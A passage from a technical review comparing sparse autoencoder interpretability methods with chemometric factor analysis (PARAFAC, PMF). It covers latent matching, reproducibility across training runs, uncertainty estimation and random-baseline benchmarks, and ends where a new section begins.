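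Each latent has a decoder direction and an encoder that determines when it fires. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions but never fire on the same input, as when a feature has split by context. They also prove that latents with perpendicular directions can always fire together.

They measure matches by dividing each latent's energy, its average squared activation, among the latents of the other SAE. The division favours pairs that fire together, and no latent can receive more energy than it has. In one pair of latents, both associated with "mom", "dad" and "my", 98.75 percent of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this accounted for only 54.76 percent of the second's energy. The second latent must therefore have had about 1.8 times as much energy, nearly half of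 which corresponded to something else. A list of best matches would count this pair as a successful match in both directions. The fractions also depend on the text, since most of the fractions they tested changed between stories about animals and stories about families.

Common latents can inflate the similarity between sparse autoencoder (SAE) codes, just as broad peaks inflate Tucker's congruence. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses these codes to match items such as equivalent mathematical statements. In correct matches, latents that fire on more than 1 percent of ordinary text contributed 56 to 91 percent of the cosine similarity. With more weight on rare latents, the common ones contributed at most 6 percent, and matching improved in all 78 test runs. Like the penalties in SSC, the weights reduce the influence of what almost all the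 compared items share.

Directions from different language models lie in different spaces, so researchers compare activations on the same text instead. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) describes pairing latents by correlation, either one to one or with several latents allowed to share a partner. Allowing shared partners gives every latent a match, even if it is a poor one. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching separately trained SAEs by their activations pairs only a minority of latents.

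Ognev and colleagues therefore trained one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, including versions of Llama and Gemma. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four shared the same set of latents. The activations of these shared latents correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of latents from separate SAEs that were matched after training. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much variance as the separate SAEs. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) takes a similar approach and compares the inputs that most strongly activate each latent in different models. For 590 candidate latents, the median overlap (shared inputs divided by all inputs in either set) was 0.569.

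Some of this agreement comes from the training itself, because SharedSAE is trained to reconstruct one model's activations from another model's code, which encourages correlated latents. The models also seem to use the shared latents somewhat differently, which is more informative. Scores for how well a latent reflects the input correlated at 0.52 between models, and scores for its effect on the output correlated at 0.48.

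SharedSAE can also add a new model while the dictionary stays fixed. The fixed dictionary reconstructed the activations of Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from a different company, about as well as the model's own SAE did. In chemistry, this is like fitting samples from a new river with the spectra of an old PARAFAC model. A good fit shows that the old components are sufficient to describe the new data, but blends of the true components could also be sufficient.

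Latents from other SAEs are a derived library. Two training runs of the same SAE share their data, design and L0, so their agreement tests repeatability. Different language models are more independent, especially if their SAEs were trained separately, but the models are still trained on similar text, and their SAEs are built on the same assumed equation. Agreement between models makes it less likely that a latent is an accident of one network, but it can't rule out an error that all SAEs tend to make.

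Researchers sometimes use derived directions as ground truth. *Beyond a Bag of Features* combines nearly perpendicular decoder directions from a Gemma SAE to create artificial activations for a recovery test. The test is valid because those directions generated the data, but recovering them doesn't show that Gemma uses them.

### Labels written by a language model

Public SAEs often come with a short description of each latent, which a language model wrote after reading the texts that activate it. The matching study above had automatic explanations for 129,642 of the 131,072 latents it used, or 99 percent. These descriptions come from the latents themselves, so even a catalogue this large isn't an independent reference library. If a latent blends two features, its description will cover the blend, or only the more obvious feature.

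A latent's description may also be inaccurate. Ognev and colleagues scored descriptions for clarity, or how well each one identifies its latent. In the four SAEs trained on single models, only 4.1 to 10.2 percent of descriptions scored at least 0.9 out of 1. The shared dictionary had a similar share, at 10.6 percent. Descriptions that were clear in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four, so a good description often applies to other models too.

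These labels are more like the name "tryptophan-like" than a measured spectrum in the USGS library. They help an analyst search for latents, but two latents with the same label may be as different as the three components called "tryptophan-like". A label provides a test only when someone checks it against texts that weren't used to write it.

### Concepts that occupy curves

A library of single directions would be inadequate if some concepts needed more than one. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that days, years, colours and temperatures lie along curves or surfaces in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an activation along such a path, from Wednesday towards Thursday for example, the model's predictions changed smoothly. They model an activation as a sum of points on such shapes:

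$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present, $m_i$ is a position on the shape of concept $i$, and $f_i$ maps that shape into activation space. If every shape is a straight ray from the origin, this is the usual model of features.

An SAE could represent a curve with a few latents that fire together and span the space the curve occupies, or it could tile the curve with latents that each cover one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found an inefficient mixture of the two. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so fired on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade. Reconstructing a curve took many more latents than the dimensions it occupied.

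Tiling can make two good dictionaries look different. Suppose the days of the week lie evenly on a circle, 51 degrees apart, and one SAE has a latent for each day. Another SAE has seven latents centred halfway between the days. Both dictionaries cover the circle equally well, but every latent is 26 degrees from its best match, a cosine of 0.90. If each SAE had four evenly spaced latents, offset in the same way, the cosine would be 0.71. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling may explain part of the disagreement between training runs.

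The evidence for widespread tiling is mixed. According to *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), if many latents tiled one shape, neighbouring latents should have very similar directions. Few latents had such close neighbours in SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, but a meaningful fraction did in SAEs on the vision model Inception-v1. The Gemma result is evidence against very fine tiling, but this test could miss coarser tiling. For example, if seven latents were spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours would have a cosine similarity of only 0.62. In their test, Bhalla and colleagues could not group the latents of one curve by comparing decoder directions, but they could by using statistics of which latents fire together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also finds that correlated activations can produce such shapes even when the directions are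 not correlated, for example in a set of twelve latents related to months.

Endmember variability poses a similar difficulty, since one name covers many vectors. Borsoi and colleagues note that physical models of leaves, such as PROSPECT-D, confine the possible spectra to a low-dimensional surface. Someone mapping forests usually wants to ignore where on that surface a leaf lies, because it is still a leaf. On the circle of days, however, position identifies the day, so a feature library that averaged over the circle, as one might average tree spectra, would erase the difference between Monday and Thursday.

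Such a library could store a subspace instead of a direction. If the rows of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the match with a latent $u$ is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert Vu \rVert}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

All the latents on the circle of days would then match one entry perfectly. But larger subspaces also match random directions more closely. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has a cosine of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ with a subspace of $k$ dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.02 for a plane but 0.16 for a subspace of 100 dimensions, so the threshold for a match should depend on $k$.

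### Standards from outside the network

Labelled concepts supply some of the independence of a measured library, which is the best reply to the comparison with OpenFluor. People annotated the birds without consulting an SAE. Some concepts also have a known geometry outside the model. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) finds that a language model's activations for stars and constellations lie on a sphere that corresponds to their positions in the night sky. Astronomers measured those positions without any neural network, so a researcher can check distances between stars as well as their names. However, a flexible enough map could fit a limited list of stars exactly, so the check should use stars that weren't used to find the sphere.

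This reply is right about the concepts it covers, but a match can still be misleading, as sodium salicylate was. Klotz and colleagues note that annotation quality limits their scores, and that a latent may match an attribute because of the background or something else that often appears with it. They therefore edited photographs of birds to change only one attribute. For TopK SAEs, larger dictionaries generally matched the annotations better, but beyond a modest size their matched latents responded less reliably to the edits.

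These edited pairs could also be used to make something closer to a pure sample. Subtracting the activation for the original photograph from that for the edited one cancels whatever the two have in common, including concepts that nobody labelled. Accidental changes by the editing program would remain, but averaging over many different birds would reduce them if they varied from bird to bird. Klotz and colleagues' bird pairs cover 45 attributes, while their largest dictionaries have 4,096 latents. Even if every attribute had its own latent, about 99 percent of the latents would have no such reference sample.

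## Repeating the analysis on new data and from new starting points

When a component has no counterpart in any library, an analyst can still repeat the analysis and see whether the component reappears. Using new data shows whether the component depends on the particular samples, and using a new starting point shows whether it depends on where the algorithm began its search. Chemists do both, while SAE researchers have mostly changed only the starting point.

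### Split-half analysis

PARAFAC starts with random numbers and improves them step by step, so it can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Murphy and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a model from several random starts and keeping the solution with the smallest error. They check that solution by comparing models fitted to separate halves of the data.

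Their tutorial uses 224 water samples from four surveys of San Francisco Bay in 2006. Murphy, Stedmon and colleagues (2013), in *Decomposition routines for Excitation Emission Matrices*, the tutorial's appendix, describe the procedure:

1. Deal the samples in turn into four quarters, A, B, C and D.
2. Join the quarters in pairs to make six halves: AB, CD, AC, BD, AD and BC.
3. Fit a separate model to each half, with the same number of components.
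4. Compare AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. Other pairings, such as AC with CD, are not allowed because the halves would share samples.
5. Accept the model if, in all three comparisons, every component has a match with a Tucker's congruence above 0.95.
6. Compare the halves with the model of the full data set.

Each half had 102 to 104 samples, so the analysis left out some of the 224. A six-component model passed all three comparisons, but its core consistency was about 2, so it would have failed the core consistency rule.

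Assigning samples to groups in turn makes the halves very similar, so the test is fairly easy to pass. Murphy and colleagues also tried a harder split in which each quarter was one survey, so that one half might contain autumn and spring and the other summer and winter. The components agreed less closely, and in the appendix's example one of the six had no match in one comparison. This may be because the least similar half had only 68 samples from 12 sites, while the others had more than 100 samples from 24 sites. Murphy and colleagues still consider this split potentially more informative. It gave reasonably strong evidence that the main fluorescing substances were the same all year, which the easier split could not show.

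The harder split can catch a component that blends two substances. Suppose the substances have the same excitation spectrum and emission spectra that don't overlap. Their signals are in a ratio of 2 to 1 in every winter sample and 1 to 2 in every summer sample, and the analyst fits only one component. If each half of the data contains both seasons equally, both models return the same even blend, with a congruence of 1. If one half is all winter and the other all summer, the blends differ and their congruence is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 5 = 0.8, so the model fails.

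Murphy and colleagues warn that nearly identical models from the two halves show only that the halves are spectrally similar, because the same wrong solution can appear in both. They therefore advise analysts to keep replicate samples together in one quarter of the data and to remove duplicates.

### Random, rotational and modelling errors

Paatero and colleagues (2014) trace the uncertainty of a PMF solution to three causes. The first is random measurement error, which makes two measurements of the same thing differ. The second is rotational ambiguity, which lets several solutions fit equally well. The third is modelling error, which occurs when the real process differs from the PMF equation, for example because a source's profile changes over time, the analyst chose the wrong number of factors, or a weak source is active too rarely to get its own factor.

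A larger data set reduces random error and usually also rotational ambiguity, but it does not necessarily reduce modelling error. Suppose that soot makes up 60 percent of diesel exhaust in winter and 50 percent in summer. PMF allows only one profile for diesel exhaust, so it will estimate about 55 percent soot, which is wrong by about 5 points in both seasons. More samples only make this wrong estimate more precise. Paatero and colleagues therefore expect modelling errors to matter most, relative to the other two, in the largest data sets. But they add that a large data set may also contain enough information to improve the model, which in this example could mean using separate profiles for winter and summer.

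By this reasoning, random error should be a minor problem for common SAE latents, since researchers train SAEs on hundreds of millions or billions of tokens. It may still matter for latents that fire only a few times per million tokens. More text won't remove modelling errors, such as those caused by a wrong L0 or a concept that lies on a curve.

### Bootstrap and displacement

The EPA's PMF software estimates uncertainty in three ways. One is the bootstrap, which draws samples at random from the original data, with replacement, until it has a new data set of the same size. On average, each new set leaves out about 37 percent of the original samples and repeats others. The software fits PMF to many such sets and pairs each new factor with the original factor whose contributions are most similar. For every number in a profile, it reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile across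 these fits.

Displacement keeps the data and changes the solution. It fixes one number in one profile, $f_{kj}$, at a new value $d$, lets everything else adjust, and measures how much the fit worsens:

$$dQ(f_{kj} = d) = Q(f_{kj} = d) - Q_{\text{opt}} \le dQ_{\max}$$

Here $Q_{\text{opt}}$ is the original weighted error. The software moves $d$ up and then down until $dQ$ reaches the limit, and the two stopping points form the interval. The smallest limit is usually 4, which corresponds to two standard deviations in ordinary least squares. In the noise-free worked example with two sources, if the second profile stays fixed, the third channel of the first profile can take any value from 0 to 2.33 without increasing $Q$. The interval would therefore cover at least this range around the true value of 1.

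Trying several limits shows which kind of uncertainty dominates. Without rotational ambiguity, the interval grows with the square root of the limit, so quadrupling the limit doubles the interval. If rotational ambiguity dominates, the interval hardly changes, because other constraints stop the displacement.

The combined method, which applies smaller displacements to each bootstrap solution, is very slow. For a data set with 30 species and 10 factors, Paatero and colleagues estimate that a set of ordinary fits takes 20 units of computing time, the bootstrap 50, displacement 3,000 and the full combined method 150,000. Displacing only one species per factor reduces the combined method's time to 5,000 units.

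Both displacement methods also count factor swaps, in which two factors gradually exchange identities without making the fit significantly worse. All the solutions in between are then equally acceptable, so the analyst can't pick one as the answer.

### How well the intervals worked

Paatero and colleagues tested the methods on artificial air samples from four sources: coal burning, soil, copper smelting and sea salt. The table shows the percentage of intervals that contained the true value, for two separately drawn subsets of the data.

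| Data | Bootstrap | Displacement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 samples, small errors | 77, 73 | 98, 100 | 100, 100 |
| 50 samples, realistic errors | 78, 81 | 95, 100 | 97, 98 |
| 261 samples, small errors | 75, 56 | 95, 94 | 98, 97 |
| 261 samples, realistic errors | 75, 59 | 92, 89 | 91, 83 |

A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the true value about 90 percent of the time, but the bootstrap ranges never did so more than 81 percent of the time. Displacement did much better, and its intervals were usually shorter. However, these tests favoured displacement, because the software was given the exact uncertainty of every measurement and the data followed the PMF equation.

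Coverage fell in all twelve comparisons when the data set grew. Paatero and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that small data sets often produce overly wide intervals, which easily contain the true value. For example, the true value for fine particles in the sea-salt factor was 0.10 micrograms per cubic metre, and displacement gave an interval of 0 to 0.69 with 50 samples and 0.06 to 0.18 with 261.

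In another test, they fitted five factors to data from the four sources and deliberately misstated the uncertainties. With 50 samples, the bootstrap reproduced the extra factor in only 20 percent of resamples, which was a clear sign that it wasn't real. With 261 samples, the model instead split coal into two factors, and the bootstrap reproduced these in 80 percent of resamples. The larger data set made the modelling error look more reproducible, but factor swaps still revealed the error in both cases.

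*Methods for estimating uncertainty in PMF solutions* (Brown, Eberly and colleagues, 2015) applied the three methods to real measurements. For 642 air samples from Sacramento, models with five and six factors were mostly stable. With seven factors, the bootstrap found the new sodium factor in only 72 percent of resamples, and factors swapped in 28 percent of the combined runs. Displacement alone produced no swaps in any model, so an analyst using only that method would have missed the problem.

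A four-factor model of 1,405 measurements taken beside a Las Vegas freeway passed both tests perfectly when they were run separately, but factors swapped in 46 percent of the runs that combined them. Brown and colleagues kept the model because its factors made chemical sense, and treated the swaps as a sign that one factor was less certain than the others.

They also caution against automatically discarding a factor that often fails to reappear. A factory that operates on only a few days will be missing from many bootstrap data sets. Its factor may still be real, but the analyst needs other evidence for it, such as the wind direction on those days. The same applies to a rare SAE latent.

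### How many latents recur

An SAE also starts from random numbers, which are determined by a seed number. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that SAE training gave similar results with two different seeds, although changing the seed also changed the text sample. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) looked at individual latents and found much less agreement.

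Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, shared 42 percent of their latents. A latent counted as shared if it had the same one-to-one match by its encoder and its decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for both. The overlap was 30 percent for an SAE with about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Longer training increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries and higher L0 values reduced it.

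Latents that didn't recur were often still interpretable. For example, one latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its best match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat consistency across runs as an essential test of an SAE. If the latents change with every run, other researchers can't replicate findings about them, and someone has to interpret each new dictionary from scratch. They also show that better agreement is possible, reaching a matched cosine score of 0.80 with 16,384-latent TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M.

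This score is an average cosine, while Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent is a share of latents, so the two aren't directly comparable. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary on a different part of the network. For each type of SAE, they chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so the score is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what an ordinary published SAE would get.

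Latents that fired more often agreed much more closely with their matches. The average cosine was 0.51 for latents that fired at most about twice per million tokens and 0.96 for the most common ones. Pairs with closer directions also had more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10, the average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs with a cosine below about 0.11.

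In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, differing only in their starting weights, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 percent. The hierarchical TopK SAE in the table is a single dictionary trained for several L0 values at once.

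| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent. The results may differ because Song and colleagues' standard SAE had many latents that rarely fired, which lowered its average consistency. The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of SAE types by stability.

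Agreement between runs is also an unreliable way to choose L0. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the L0 of their TopK SAEs from 32 to 80, the share of unstable latents rose from 5.3 to 11.8 percent, so a researcher looking only for agreement would choose the lowest value. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a low L0 makes latents blend features, and separate runs could learn the same blends. Even perfect agreement can be meaningless, because two SAEs with the same frozen decoder would have identical directions even if those directions were arbitrary.

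### Latents from a larger set

One could reply that the latents that don't recur are still correct. If a network has far more features than an SAE has latents, each run may learn a different subset of the network's features.

Song and colleagues' synthetic tests show that runs can differ even when their latents are accurate. They gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features. The matched latents had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77 because each run used its surplus latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, which is closer to the situation the reply describes, agreement between runs fell to 0.60. The match with the true features also fell, to 0.75, so those runs didn't differ only because they learned different correct features.

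Paulo and Belrose's figures further limit the reply. If every latent had the same 42 percent chance of recurring in another run, only about 1 percent would be missing from all eight other runs, but about 35 percent of latents appeared in just one of the nine SAEs. The 42 and 35 percent figures roughly fit if 38 percent of latents always recur and each of the rest has a 7 percent chance of recurring in any one run. If the rest came from a fixed set of equally likely features, that set would need about 290,000 members. A set that large is possible, but overlap between runs can't show whether its members are real features or arbitrary directions.

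Gerasimov and colleagues offer a different defence, based on their finding that unstable latents lie mostly in a part of activation space that is itself much the same across runs. Each run may therefore describe the same region with different directions. In a synthetic test with 32 dimensions, they placed 20 of 100 features in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

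The synthetic test shows that the mechanism can work, but the evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of roughly 460, about 60 percent of the 768 available. A random direction would have a cosine of about 0.77 with a subspace that large, so we can infer little about any one latent from its lying within the subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises through this mechanism.

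The researchers also tested how much the unstable latents matter by removing them. This barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for the unstable latents' lower activity. Word fragments were mentioned in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11 percent for stable ones. Researchers can therefore reasonably rely on the stable latents for a general account of what a layer does. But an average over many latents could hide one that matters a lot in rare situations. Anyone who bases an argument on a single latent still needs to know whether it recurs and, if it doesn't, what other evidence supports it.

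### Changing the text

Paulo and Belrose kept the training text and its order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Their experiments are therefore closer to PARAFAC's random restarts than to its split-half test. There is less evidence about what happens when the text changes. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *FaithfulSAE*, which reports that SAEs agree more across seeds when they train on text generated by the language model. Its explanation is that text from other sources may partly differ from what the model learned to handle.

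Training on more text makes latents more stable only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8 percent. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also studies how reproducibility depends on the amount of data, and states in its subtitle that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

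A researcher could adapt the Bay example's split-half test to SAEs by dividing a text collection into four quarters, training an SAE on each of the six halves (pairs of quarters), and making the same three comparisons. Copies of the same document, such as a software licence, should stay in one quarter, as replicate water samples do. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same half with different seeds would show how much disagreement comes from the starting point alone.

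For the harder version, the quarters could be fiction, news, law and computer code. Only one half in each comparison would contain code, so a latent for a programming construct would have no match in the other half even if it were correct. The main substances in San Francisco Bay were present in every season, and the harder test is likewise fair only for features that occur in all four kinds of text, such as grammar or negation. If a latent for one of these features changed direction between halves, it would probably contain something specific to one kind of text.

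### A displacement test for one latent

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so a test on a single dictionary would be useful. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that six simple statistics from one training run can predict which latents will recur. The best single predictor is how densely other latents surround a given latent. But these predictions don't show how far a latent could move or in what direction.

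PMF's displacement method could be adapted to measure this. The following procedure is a proposal based on the PMF method. Take a latent with direction $d_i$ and choose a perpendicular direction $v$ that might contaminate it, such as the part of a frequently co-occurring latent's direction that is perpendicular to $d_i$. Then turn the latent by an angle $\theta$:

$$d_i(\theta) = \cos\theta\; d_i + \sin\theta\; v$$

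An analyst can fix the latent in its new direction, retrain everything else from its current values, and measure the increase in loss, repeating this with larger angles until the increase reaches a preset limit. A latent that can turn 40 degrees before this happens is poorly determined in that direction, even if it has a convincing description.

The main difficulty is choosing the limit, because activations don't have the measurement uncertainties that PMF uses. One option is to base it on how much the loss normally varies between seeds. The total loss would also be too insensitive to changes in a rare latent. Suppose a latent fires on 0.2 percent of tokens and accounts for 5 percent of the activation's squared length when it does. Rotating the latent by 30 degrees and adjusting only its strength would add an error of 1.25 percent on those tokens, but only 0.0025 percent averaged over all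 tokens. The researcher should therefore measure the loss on tokens where the latent originally fired.

An inactive or neighbouring latent could also move into the empty direction during retraining, which would keep the loss low even though the original direction was still needed. If another latent ends up close to the original $d_i$, the researcher should record this as a swap, not as a wide interval.

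The loss might also fall during the test. In PMF, a substantial drop in $Q$ means that the original solution wasn't the best fit, and the analyst has to start again. For an SAE, a drop could mean that training had stopped too early, so the researcher should first continue training without moving the latent. SynthSAEBench would be a good place to try the method because the researcher could count how often the intervals include the true directions.

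### What authors should report

Chemists' software records much of the necessary information automatically. When an analyst exports a validated PARAFAC model from the tutorial's toolbox, the file includes the preprocessing, the constraints, the type of starting values, the convergence criterion, the explained variance and the core consistency. It also records how the analyst split the samples and which comparisons succeeded, so a reader can tell an easy split from a hard one.

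For PMF, Brown and colleagues ask authors to report, among other things:

- how $Q$ changes with the number of factors, and how far it is from its expected value
- how they set the measurement uncertainties and treated missing or very low values
- any constraints, with reasons
- the number of bootstrap resamples, and how often each factor reappeared
- which species they displaced, any drop in $Q$, and the number of swaps
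- the width of the interval for each species that identifies a factor

They also recommend against using a solution if its factors swap at the smallest displacement limit. If $Q$ falls by more than 1 percent during displacement, authors should probably find a better fit and repeat the test before publishing the displacement results. If four factors fit badly but five are poorly determined, authors should report both models.

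The requests to SAE researchers are less detailed. Song and colleagues want authors to routinely report a consistency score with reconstruction error and sparsity, preferably broken down by how often latents fire. Reporting the cosine threshold for a match would also help, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold lowers the share of stable latents for every type of SAE they tested. Authors should also state whether the runs used different text as well as different seeds.

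Naming factors requires the same care. Paatero and colleagues give the example of a factor that an analyst calls "diesel vehicles" because it contains a lot of elemental carbon. If the uncertainty interval for elemental carbon includes zero, the factor may not represent diesel vehicles, and they recommend calling it "factor F1" instead. If a latent appears in only one run, SAE authors could likewise refer to it by its number until they have other evidence for its description.

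## Scores that need no ground truth, and random baselines for them

A component can recur in every run and still be wrong. Most real data have no ground truth to check it against, so researchers in both fields often rely on scores that don't need any. Before building their laboratory scenes, Zhao and colleagues reviewed the scores that unmixing papers used on real images and found none of them convincing.

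Many papers reported reconstruction error, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a lower error doesn't necessarily mean better unmixing, especially where light mixes non-linearly. Other papers fed the estimated abundances to a classifier and compared its output with labelled land cover. This test is coarse because a pixel that is 60 percent tree still counts as "tree" if the method estimates 90 percent. Some papers used another algorithm's output as the standard, for example by comparing matrix factorisation with fully constrained least squares. Such comparisons have the same weakness as the least-squares reference answers for scenes like Urban.

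SAE researchers use close equivalents. Explained variance corresponds to reconstruction error, and sparse probing to the classification test. In sparse probing, the researcher picks the latents that differ most between texts with and without a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a simple classifier on them. Automated labelling scores measure whether a language model can predict, from a latent's machine-written description, which other texts will activate it. Editing scores have no equivalent in Zhao and colleagues' list. In the RAVEL test, a researcher copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model's output now puts Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

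### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether these scores can distinguish an ordinary SAE from one that training can only partly change. They built three such baselines:

- The Frozen Decoder has random directions that never change, but its encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder also starts from random directions. They can move as long as their cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
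- The Frozen Encoder has random encoder weights, so training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. They used 500 million tokens, 32 latents per dimension and L0 values from 80 to 320. The table gives results averaged over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, at an L0 of 160.

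| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract uses the best baseline for each score when it reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in labelling (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder, which is much worse than the trained SAE at editing, and the editing score comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which is worse at probing, particularly with five latents. Across all layers and SAE types, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing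 and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the other 19 probing and editing comparisons is weak evidence that the baselines perform equally well.

The editing results also depend on the layer. On Llama, one Frozen Decoder collapsed, with zero explained variance and probing at the chance level of 0.5. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that changes nothing would get about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52. The test does little to separate good dictionaries from bad ones on either layer, so the editing comparison depends mainly on layer 12.

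### Which half of the autoencoder a score measures

An experiment in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) helps interpret these baselines. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Chanin also made a version with random weights throughout and a threshold set to give the same L0.

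| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated labelling | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling had no noticeable effect on probing or labelling because both tests depend only on when latents fire. These tests measure the encoder, which is trained in the Frozen Decoder, so its good probing score doesn't show that random latents would do equally well. The Frozen Encoder is a fairer baseline for these tests. It scored 0.638 on single-latent probing, where chance is 0.5 and the trained SAE scored 0.721. Only about 30 percent of its latents had labelling scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

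The Frozen Decoder shows that a latent can fire on a recognisable set of inputs while its decoder direction is arbitrary. A good label for those inputs is therefore not evidence that the direction is correct. Anyone who uses the direction to change the model's behaviour needs separate evidence for it.

Chanin's random SAE also shows how high a random baseline can score. Its probing accuracy of 0.744 could be mistaken for that of a weak but meaningful dictionary. The trained SAE covers only about 45 percent of the distance from this baseline to a perfect score.

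### How much a nearly frozen direction can learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the Soft-Frozen Decoder can hardly align with real features. They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. This means that almost no feature can be matched exactly, but a latent can still move a long way towards one. Let $s$ be a latent's starting direction and $f$ a feature perpendicular to it, both of length one. The constraint allows

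$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,f$$

This direction has length one, a cosine of 0.8 with its start and a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost every feature, so a latent that starts there can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any of them. The closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature.

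Several latents could do better together. Suppose $n$ latents fire equally strongly for one feature, and each combines 0.6 of the feature with 0.8 of its own random start. The feature parts add up while the random parts mostly don't, so the sum has a cosine with the feature of about

$$\frac{0.6\,n}{\sqrt{0.36\,n^2 + 0.64\,n}}$$

This is 0.83 for four latents and 0.92 for ten. With 160 latents active at a time, an SAE could use several for one important feature. This is an inference from the geometry, and the published scores don't show whether trained Soft-Frozen SAEs do this.

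An experiment with tighter constraints gives some evidence that the directions are learned. The last row of the table shows the Frozen Decoder with the same kind of random start, which is why its explained variance is lower than in the earlier table.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
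| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Letting the directions turn by just 18 degrees raised the editing score from 0.562 to 0.681. Probing showed no consistent trend, as expected, because it ignores decoder directions. The Soft-Frozen Decoder is therefore a constrained learner, not a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues' broader criticism still holds for individual latents. An SAE whose directions must stay far from nearly every feature can edit as well as an unconstrained one, so a high editing score doesn't show that each direction is accurate.

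### Dictionaries for networks that learned nothing

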